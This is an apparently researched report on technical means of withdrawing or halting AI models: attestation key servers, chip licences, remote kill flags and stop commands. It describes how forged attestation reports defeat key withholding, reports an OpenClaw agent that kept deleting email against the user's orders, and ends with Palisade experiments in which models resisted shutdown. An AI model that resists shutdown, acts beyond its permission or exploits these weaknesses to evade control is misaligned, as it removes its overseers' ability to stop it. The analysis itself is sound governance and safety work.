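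Companies already sell the components for this. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes releasing a long-lived secret to machines that pass attestation so they can recover stored data after a restart. Nvidia has a reference design for running proprietary models on customers' own servers, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example with two AMD processors and eight Nvidia GPUs. Both designs are meant to keep data or weights secret, but the same key server could also stop a model.

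Whoever sets the key server's rules can withdraw the model by changing one rule, after which no machine can get the decryption key needed to start it. Like a permitted list, this also covers forgotten copies, because an encrypted checkpoint can't run while its key stays on the server.

Withholding the key can't stop a model that is already running, because the decrypted weights are already in memory. The developer therefore needs leases, which are permissions that expire. The measured software has to request a renewal at regular intervals, and it must stop the model and erase the weights if none arrives. Attestation makes this rule harder to evade, because removing it changes the software's measurement, and the key server won't send the key to the altered version. But the chip doesn't enforce the lease itself, so the developer has to write the rule into the software correctly, and the software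 needs a clock that the machine's owner can't set back.

As with tokens, a shorter lease makes a withdrawal take effect sooner. A one-hour lease limits the delay to an hour. If 10,000 servers each renew halfway through the lease, they make 480,000 renewals a day, or between five and six a second, which an ordinary service can handle. The greater drawback is that if the key server goes down, the first models stop after 30 minutes and all of them stop within an hour.

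The machine's operator can also stop the system by blocking the renewals. This adds little to the operator's power, because the host can always refuse to run a protected machine, as Google's security review of TDX notes. Accidental attestation failures are a bigger nuisance. In one advisory, NVIDIA warned that some GPUs were failing attestation because its own diagnostics had permanently switched off a faulty memory channel. The repair changed the GPU's measurements, and older drivers treated the change as a mismatch. A key server that required every measurement to match would have cut off a working machine.

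### TEE.fail: forged reports that passed

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack affected Intel's SGX and TDX and the newest version of AMD's SEV-SNP. It required physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

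In the most serious result for shutdown, the researchers extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign any report for unprotected software, and verifiers accepted it. They also passed attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing while running AI workloads outside any protected area, because the GPU's protection depended on the processor's. They extracted signing keys from software inside a protected machine on AMD's processors.

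An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from parts available second-hand and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

A single forged report would defeat the scheme for withholding keys. The key server would send the decryption key to a machine that only appears to be protected, and the owner could save an unencrypted copy of the weights. The owner could then keep running that copy even if the lease expired or the key server's rules changed. The developer could encrypt future versions with a new key, but the owner would still have this one.

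### The manufacturers' reply, and what changed in 2026

Intel said in its announcement *TEE.fail* (October 28, 2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had responded the same way to Battering RAM, an earlier physical attack.

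Intel also has a practical reason for its reply. It told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Its early SGX chips had stronger encryption but could protect at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to 1 TB. The older design couldn't protect a model with 140 GB of weights, and a scalable replacement needs more research.

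In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) concedes that "these attacks require physical access" but argues that this is exactly the threat the technology is supposed to address. Confidential computing promises to protect customers from their cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. Intel's marketing doesn't make it obvious that such access can defeat the protection. Its 2026 platform security report still advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads (Intel, 2026).

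Physical attacks became cheaper in 2026. In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented an attack that needs one brief visit to the server and $159 in parts, not counting labour and development. On Intel TDX, they made their own machine pass attestation as if it were running someone else's trusted software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack of its kind to work on the memory in today's cloud servers.

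Server hardware seems to have had no matching improvement. AMD announced tamper-resistant hardware in November (Amir 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but it appears to be for the company's Versal Gen 2 adaptive chips, a separate product line from the server processors that TEE.fail affected.

The bigger change has been in how people use the reports. Chuang and colleagues say that some operators now also check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors whose location they know. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines alongside the chip's own report. All these measures give up part of the original promise, because the relying party again has to trust whoever guards the building.

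Checking the location is also difficult. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a secure internet connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine after the client had checked a genuine one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

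Some recent attacks don't need physical access, so the manufacturers can't give the same reply. *Mior* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that extracts data from protected AMD machines, and AMD listed that flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In August, Intel issued updates for flaws in TDX's firmware that it rated as high severity (Intel, 2026). Manufacturers evidently accept responsibility for software flaws, but a key server has to treat every machine as suspect until it is patched.

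### A guarded data centre and a hostile owner

In a guarded data centre run by a trusted firm, the manufacturers' reply is mostly reasonable. The likely threats are remote intruders, careless administrators and perhaps AI agents that have gained administrator rights, as OpenAI's did in July. None of them can open a server and attach a device, so confidential computing still protects the weights from them unless they can exploit a software flaw like the one in *Mior*.

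Guards don't eliminate the risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get the brief access needed: a dishonest technician or contractor, tampering with the hardware in transit, and a government that compels the operator to allow it. A firm can reduce the first two risks with locked racks, cameras and inspections on delivery, but can do much less about the third.

A trusted firm, however, hardly needs attestation to shut down a model, because it can unload the weights or cut the power when ordered to. Attestation mainly helps keep intruders from copying the weights, since the firm could not shut down the copies. It also gives outsiders some evidence of what the firm is running.

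Hardware attestation would be most valuable at a site whose owner wants to keep a withdrawn model running, but the manufacturers' reply amounts to a warning not to rely on it there. The owner has physical access for as long as necessary and can practise attacks on spare machines. A developer that sends encrypted weights to such a site should probably assume that a determined owner can eventually get a usable copy. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of large generative models, doesn't solve this problem because it also leaves physical attacks out of scope.

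Many customers fall between these two cases. If a bank runs a licensed model on its own servers, its staff have physical access to the hardware, but the bank has little reason to attack it and would risk a lawsuit if it did. For a customer like this, a lease would work well against forgotten servers and staff who ignore a withdrawal notice.

One hostile owner can also weaken the scheme for everybody else. Chuang and colleagues found they could use a stolen attestation key to sign forged reports on any processor. If a key server accepts every genuine Intel chip, its security depends on the worst-guarded chip in the world. Its operator can avoid this by accepting only listed chips in known places, but must then keep the list up to date.

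### Revoking a chip's key

If a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a chip's key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Intel issues the certificates for its chips and publishes lists of the revoked ones. Verifiers that check the current list will then reject any report signed with the stolen key, including genuine reports from the original chip.

The TEE.fail researchers had set up a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists to block them. It asked everyone who checks such reports to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025, twelve days after its first announcement. Intel also warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot would keep accepting the fakes because it used an old stored copy of the list. As with API keys, the revocation depended on each verifier refreshing its list.

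The researchers made this case easy by demonstrating the theft in public. If a thief used a stolen key quietly, the reports would look genuine and Intel would have no obvious reason to revoke anything. Intel invites people who suspect misuse to contact its security team, but this only helps if someone notices the misuse.

Nvidia runs an online service that reports the current status of its certificates. The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. If a key server reused an answer like that for the full day and granted one-hour leases, a GPU could keep running a model for up to 25 hours after Nvidia revoked its certificate. Sites without an internet connection can keep a local copy of the revocation data, as NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* explains, but someone has to keep it current.

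The manufacturer decides whether to revoke a chip's certificate, and the relying party decides how to respond. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold, a milder status that produces a warning, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. A key server could refuse the key because of that warning or ignore it. A developer that wants to cut off a suspect chip can tell its own key server to refuse that chip without waiting for the manufacturer.

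### Honest users of the same chips

Revoking one chip's certificate affects only the machine it is in, but the machine's current owner may have done nothing wrong. When a GPU's certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The GPU may still work, but it can no longer get weights from a key server that requires attestation.

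Second-hand chips make this problem worse. In a post on Intel's public forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a customer named Elod pointed out that a thief could extract a processor's key months or years before the buyer installs it. Elod asked whether Intel could give such a processor a new key, how long that would take, and whether locking the machine away afterwards would be enough. Intel doesn't appear to have answered on the forum.

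Flaws that an update can fix need a different procedure, because they affect every chip of a given type. Intel releases the fix and later changes its reference data so that machines without the fix count as out of date. The delay gives honest customers time to install the update before they could lose service. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the default reference data changes 12 months after Intel discloses the flaws, so for those disclosed on February 10, 2026, the change comes on February 10, 2027.

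Relying parties can use the new data from the first day. A key server for dangerous weights probably should do so, since attackers can read about the flaws as soon as Intel discloses them. Customers would then have to update quickly or lose the model at their next renewal. A hospital might reasonably want a few weeks to test the update first, and the developer could allow that in its rules without accepting old firmware from everyone else.

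Neither procedure works well against physical attacks like TEE.fail. Intel can't fix the affected processors with an update, and revoking the certificates of every vulnerable processor would cut off several generations of servers, nearly all of them run by honest operators. Intel can revoke keys it knows were stolen, but the other processors remain vulnerable to the same attack and still pass attestation.

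## Chips that need a licence to run

A GPU with a revoked certificate can still run any unencrypted model its owner has. Some researchers want chips to need a signed licence that expires, and to refuse to compute without a new one. No data-centre AI chip on sale seems to work this way. The US Congress may soon pass a weaker requirement for a way to check whether someone has smuggled an exported chip.

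### From a licence file to a halted chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip made for data centres. It would work like this:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for one chip, valid for a limited period.
2. The module checks that the licence is genuine and current, and that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) is up to date.
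3. If both checks pass, the chip runs normally.
4. If either fails, the module blocks the chip until the owner supplies a new licence or installs the update.

The issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence, for instance if the owner bought it in breach of an export agreement. Confirming that the chip has stopped is harder, because if licence requests from a hidden chip cease, the issuer can't tell whether the chip has halted or its owner has bypassed the check.

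Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licensing scheme that manufacturers might deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, makes sure it hasn't used that licence before, and counts down the allowance as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which at two billion cycles a second would last just under six days of use.

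The chip counts cycles, so it doesn't need the trustworthy clock that a lease on decrypted weights needs. But the licences don't expire, so an owner who had saved ten could run a chip for about 58 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for a signed report from the chip, showing that the owner has used the old licences, before they grant new ones.

Other proposals differ in how the allowance is set or what happens when it runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set each chip's quota of calculations, which would give governments a "pause button" for AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password. When the licence expires, the chip could either shut down or run at reduced capacity. Slowing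 the chip would do less harm than shutting it down if a hospital's renewal failed to arrive, but it might also leave a dangerous model running.

If a single module checks the licence, someone with physical access has only one part to attack. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small checking circuits across the chip. Each circuit also does some of the chip's essential work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. To use the chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of the circuits without disrupting that work. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like Nvidia's H100.

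The main version of this design stores only the issuer's public key on the chip, so the chip holds no secret to extract, unlike the processors in the TEE.fail attack. The circuits could still contain flaws that halt honest users' chips. Petrie also expects some owners of isolated data centres to object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of data with a licence request.

When a chip's licence lapses, everything on the chip stops running, whichever model caused the concern. The present designs therefore can't do what Anthropic did in June, when it withdrew one model and left the others running. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular weights.

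### An expiring licence and an order to stop

Petrie chose expiry because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal, which he described to Hall in September 2026, is in effect a licence that lasts one minute. Orders and licences fail in quite different ways:

| What goes wrong | With an order to stop | With an expiring licence |
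|---|---|---|
| The owner blocks messages | The chip keeps running | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| The issuer goes offline | Chips keep running, and nobody can stop them remotely | Chips stop one after another as their licences run out |
| Someone copies the issuer's signing key | The thief can stop other people's chips | The thief can keep chips running without permission |
| The issuer loses its signing key | Nobody can send a valid order | All the chips stop, perhaps for good |

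A longer licence lets honest users keep running through a longer outage, but it also lets a dangerous system run for longer. If chips hold seven-day licences and renew them daily, the issuer could be offline for six days before any chip halted. But a chip could also run for up to seven days after the regulator decided to stop it, which is far longer than OpenAI's agents took to break into Hugging Face.

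Licences that last for days are therefore better suited to dealing with smuggled chips than to emergencies. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would suit many emergencies better, but it would also bring the wrongful halts described earlier. Petrie prefers licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

Even if licences expire, someone still has to decide to stop a dangerous system. With a million licensed chips, an issuer would have to automate nearly all renewals, so the system would keep getting them until an official stepped in. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Regulators presumably need the right policies too.

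### Nvidia and the H20 dispute

By the summer of 2025, a US lawmaker had proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and refuse to start in some circumstances, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. That summer, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, suspected that American chips already contained similar controls. It summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls.

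CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had any such feature. He repeated the denial in a blog post soon after the summons, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). No public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 seems to have emerged.

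Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that nobody should build such controls, mainly because a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers, so that one flaw can't bring down a system, while a remote switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, among much else, so a mistaken shutdown could hurt people who have nothing to do with AI policy.

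Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could decrypt them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence.

Reber also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can find or erase remotely, because the owner chooses to use that feature. Reber likens a compulsory switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia says it supports optional monitoring and repair software that customers use knowingly.

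Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing such a requirement, since buyers abroad may avoid chips that a US agency could switch off. The H20 affair suggests that this worry is realistic. Chinese officials publicly questioned Nvidia about an off switch that it says the chip doesn't have, and a law requiring one would make their suspicions much harder to dismiss.

### What supporters of licences answer

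CNAS had addressed part of this argument in a report a year and a half earlier, where it said that on-chip controls don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. The buyer would know about the licence, just as a buyer of commercial software knows that it needs a product key. The controls would mainly apply to data-centre chips, which leaves out many of the devices on Nvidia's list. CNAS thinks limited versions might also be useful on consumer GPUs if governments restrict their export.

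Openness addresses the objection about secret back doors, but not the one about a single point of failure. How serious that second risk is depends on the design. A thief who copied a licence issuer's key could mostly only let chips run, and would have to take over the issuer or cut it off to stop them. A copied key would be bad for export control, but much less dangerous for a hospital than a forged order to stop.

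Petrie would also require several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two thirds of an approved group. If any two of three regulators can sign, an attacker needs two keys to forge a licence, and chips keep running if one regulator goes offline. Requiring all three signatures makes forgery harder, but lets any one regulator halt every chip by refusing to sign. Giving each batch of chips its own key would further limit the damage from stolen keys, and backup copies in several places would guard against losing a key.

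Chips already rely on a central key. An H100 accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and Petrie warns that someone with that signing key could make altered firmware look genuine. Requiring a licence would add considerably to this existing risk, because a chip can keep using its current firmware if the manufacturer's signing service fails, but would need a new licence once the old one expired.

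Replacing a stolen key for signing licences could be very difficult. In Petrie's firmware version, an update could change the regulator's public key. The later design wires the public key permanently into the circuits to prevent tampering, so if someone stole the matching signing key, those circuits would accept forged licences for the rest of the chip's life. A break in the signature method would have the same effect, and that seems less remote since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings on cryptography this month. Petrie recommends mixing circuits that use different methods, including some that use no cryptography.

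Supporters have a weaker answer to who should hold this power. Petrie thinks chipmakers shouldn't decide on licences, because they have a conflict of interest, but leaves open which regulators should. After the US order against Fable in June, a foreign government considering licensed American chips would have reason to worry about a similar order, even if no hacker ever stole a key. Sharing control among several countries could reduce that worry, but they would first have to agree on when to refuse a renewal.

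Licences might also help Nvidia's sales. CNAS and Petrie both suggest that the US government could relax some export restrictions on chips with adequate controls. A chipmaker might accept a licence system to keep a market it would otherwise lose, provided customers there still wanted the chips.

### Knowing where a chip is

Much of the current debate is about locating chips rather than disabling them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats location checks and licences as different mechanisms. A location check gives the exporter or the government evidence of where a chip is, but a smuggled chip that fails the check can keep running.

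One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a message and measure how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection can also cause a delay. The server must also verify that the right chip answered, which normally depends on a secret in the chip that is vulnerable to the physical attacks described earlier.

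A government could combine the two mechanisms by issuing each new licence only after the chip passes a location check. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check before each chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

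### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, is milder. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025 after reports that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through grey markets, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

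In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip (main clauses quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

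The mechanism need not be in the chip, because Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements from companies or location signals. A second rule, also due within a year, would require exporters to report any evidence of tampering and any chips whose location they couldn't confirm. These requirements concern detection, so a chip that failed a check could keep running.

Commerce would have two years to assess stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, could take up to two more years to do so. If the bill became law this month, the requirement might not come until late 2030. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the original bill had shorter deadlines, and that regular audits give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

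In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions of the proposal, according to Newsroom America. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

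Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source. But his account is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The two statements may also be compatible, since a company could build a location check fairly easily and still be unable to promise that it would work against a skilled smuggler. Foster's account is about tracking, so it doesn't show that Nvidia considers a compulsory operating licence feasible.

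Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorization act, along with two other measures on chip exports to China. Chinese officials had objected to the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

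Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But on December 4, Congress had not released or passed the final text of the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its final wording could differ from the March version.

### What chips can do now, and the chips already sold

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a chip remotely? |
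|---|---|---|
| Firmware checks at startup | Shipped, for example in Nvidia's H100 | No, but they block unsigned firmware |
| Fleet Intelligence | Announced by Nvidia as a tool for customers | No, it monitors chips |
| Location checks or audits for exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | No, they detect diversion |
| Licences through a firmware update | Petrie's 2024 design | Yes, by withholding renewal |
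| Licence circuits throughout the chip | Petrie's 2025 design | Yes, by withholding renewal |

CNAS says that some companies already use operating licences on other hardware, and that AI chips have many of the parts needed to support them. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a version implemented in firmware could be ready within a year. More than two and a half years later, no manufacturer seems to have released one. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 can reject altered or outdated firmware, but it doesn't show whether the chip has enough secure memory to record used licences.

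A firmware update could in principle reach chips that companies have already sold, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. This might persuade a large cloud company, but it would do little to persuade the owner of smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose and can keep the old firmware.

The design with thousands of circuits would not affect any existing chip, because manufacturers would have to build the circuits in. The Chip Security Act's main requirement would also not cover most earlier chips. It applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already in its owner's data centre would not be covered unless it moved or changed hands. The requirement also wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

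Newer chips would fairly soon provide most of the computing power. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after 30 months. But as long as the older chips worked, they could still run any model they can run today.

As with attestation, the main thing missing is protection against an owner who opens the machine. CNAS says chipmakers would have to strengthen their chips' security features before governments could rely on licences when the owner is hostile. It recommends starting with tamper-evident chips, which show lasting signs of interference, and inspecting them periodically. Later chips would be tamper-proof, making inspections less important. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate protection with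 18 months to four years of work. It also recommends keeping a record of who owns each chip and offering a public prize for finding flaws in current chips.

Even a fairly secure licence may do more to prevent the training of a large new model than to stop someone running a copy of an existing one. Petrie aimed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, where the cost of defeating the protection on each one would add up to an enormous sum. Someone with stolen weights may need only one server with eight GPUs to run a smaller model, so they could put far more effort into each chip, or buy eight older ones that never needed a licence.

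## Remote flags and stop commands: whether a running system halts

A chip licence that lasts for days won't stop an agent that is deleting files now. People who need to stop a running system quickly usually either change a setting that the software checks or tell the agent to stop. Software enforces the setting whatever the model does, but a typed order may work only if the model reads and follows it.

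### Who carries out the stop

A model by itself only produces text. An agent also needs software that sends the model a task, reads its reply, carries out the action specified in it and sends back the result, repeating this until the task is done. A remote kill flag is a setting that this software checks, for instance before each call to the model and before each action. Once an operator changes the flag, the software stops calling the model and carries out no more actions. This doesn't depend on what the model would output next, because the model produces no further replies.

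An instruction to stop enters the model's input as text, alongside the original task and any emails or web pages the agent has read. The model generates its next reply from all of this text, so the instruction works only if the model follows it. The model may end the work immediately, finish the current step first, or continue if it misinterprets the instruction or gives the task more weight.

Remote flags also take time to halt a system. Suppose the software refreshes its copy of the flag every 30 seconds and a single action can take two minutes. If the operator sets the flag just after one refresh and the agent starts an action just before the next, the system might not halt for two and a half minutes. As with any kill mechanism, the agent must also be unable to interfere with the software that checks the flag.

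### Google's emergency switch in June 2025

Google's cloud outage of June 12, 2025, shows in unusual detail how long a remote flag can take to work, though it did not involve a misbehaving model. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from Ventrata, whose online checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Google runs a program, Service Control, in each of its regions to check that every API request has permission and is within its quota. On May 29, Google added a new quota check and a "red button" to turn it off. The new code crashed on blank fields, but nobody noticed because no policy had triggered that code yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Copies reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly worldwide.

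| Time from the start | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the switch |
| About 25 minutes | The switch was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were recovering first |
| About 1 hour | Google published its first incident report |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The us-central1 region had fully recovered |

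The switch took 40 minutes to stop a bad policy that had spread in seconds. Google had built the switch in advance and its engineers found the cause quickly, but they needed about 15 minutes to get it ready and up to 15 more to roll it out. A company that relies on a kill flag should time the whole procedure, from the decision to the last server, because having a flag doesn't mean it will work quickly.

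Recovery took longest in us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, because the restarting copies of Service Control all sent requests to the same database at once and overloaded it. The usual remedy is to make each program wait a random time before retrying, and to lengthen the wait after each failure. For example, 6,000 requests that would all arrive in one second come to ten a second when spread evenly over ten minutes. Service Control didn't do this, so engineers had to limit how many copies restarted and send some of the traffic to other databases.

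The same thing could happen when an operator lifts a stop on thousands of agents. A difficult restart gives staff another reason to hesitate before stopping anything.

Two of Google's planned repairs are sensible for a quota check but would be wrong for a kill flag. The company promised to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks requests, and to spread global settings gradually, so that engineers can catch mistakes. A kill flag that failed open would leave a dangerous agent running whenever the flag service crashed, and a gradual rollout would leave some copies running longer than others. But a flag that reaches every server in seconds would spread a mistaken or forged stop as fast as the faulty policy did. Operators could let a stop for a single agent take effect everywhere at once and require a second person to approve one that affects all customers.

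The outage also took down the system Google uses to report incidents, and some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud. A company that monitors its agents from the same cloud that runs them could order a stop during an outage and have no way to confirm that the agents had stopped.

### The agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue works on AI alignment and safety at Meta. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent, running on a Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so. The same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but this time the agent started deleting emails.

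Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, preserved Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

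A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing older parts with a summary. Yue says the deletion began because her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction to wait. A safety rule that exists only in the conversation can be lost this way. A mail token that let the agent read but not delete would have prevented the deletion however much of the conversation was summarised.

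The program's code suggests that four messages in a row failed to stop the agent because of how OpenClaw recognises stop commands. Compaction doesn't explain the failure, since all four arrived after the deletion had begun. OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a short list of stop words, and if the whole message matches, the software ends the run without consulting the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the record of a code change made soon after the incident, shows that the list had until then contained the command "/stop" and the single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched. If she was running a recent version, they probably reached the model as ordinary text or waited in a queue, and the word "stop" on its own would have ended the run.

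The developers evidently drew the same conclusion. In version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in other languages to the list of stop phrases. The code change also added "stop don't do anything", so three of her four messages would now work.

Adding stop phrases to the list helps only partly, because people under pressure will always use other wordings. "Stop deleting my email", for example, isn't on the current list. A looser rule that ended the run on any message containing "stop" would also end it when someone asked for directions to a bus stop. A stop button avoids the problem, and OpenClaw's control panel has one, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone.

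According to the current manual, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, any other message sent during a run guides it by default, the next time the software calls the model. Users can change this so that every new message aborts the run. That would be safer for a task like Yue's, but annoying for people who like to add details as the agent works. For programs the agent has left running in the background, the manual's separate procedure is to ask the agent to end them, so part of the clean-up still depends on the model.

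The agent kept to its plan for finishing the task despite repeated messages from the phone, so Yue had to go to the machine that was running the agent. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stay on.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, has tested more directly whether models let themselves be shut down. Its study, first titled *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, covered 13 models from several developers. AI Democratic Governance's *Shutdown resistance* reports more than 100,000 trials.

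*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a Palisade test in which a model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next request would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. When given no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

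Palisade then told the models to allow a shutdown. According to Thorstad, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording that included the same phrase about priority. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the test. Palisade tested the instruction in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and Thorstad's figures are for the user's message. If placement explains the gap, it is awkward for developers,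 because most of them would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

Even a 2% resistance rate is a poor result for a kill mechanism. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the message board in OpenAI's July incident. If an operator ordered that many agents to stop and 2% resisted, about 24 would still be running.

### Why a task can be enough

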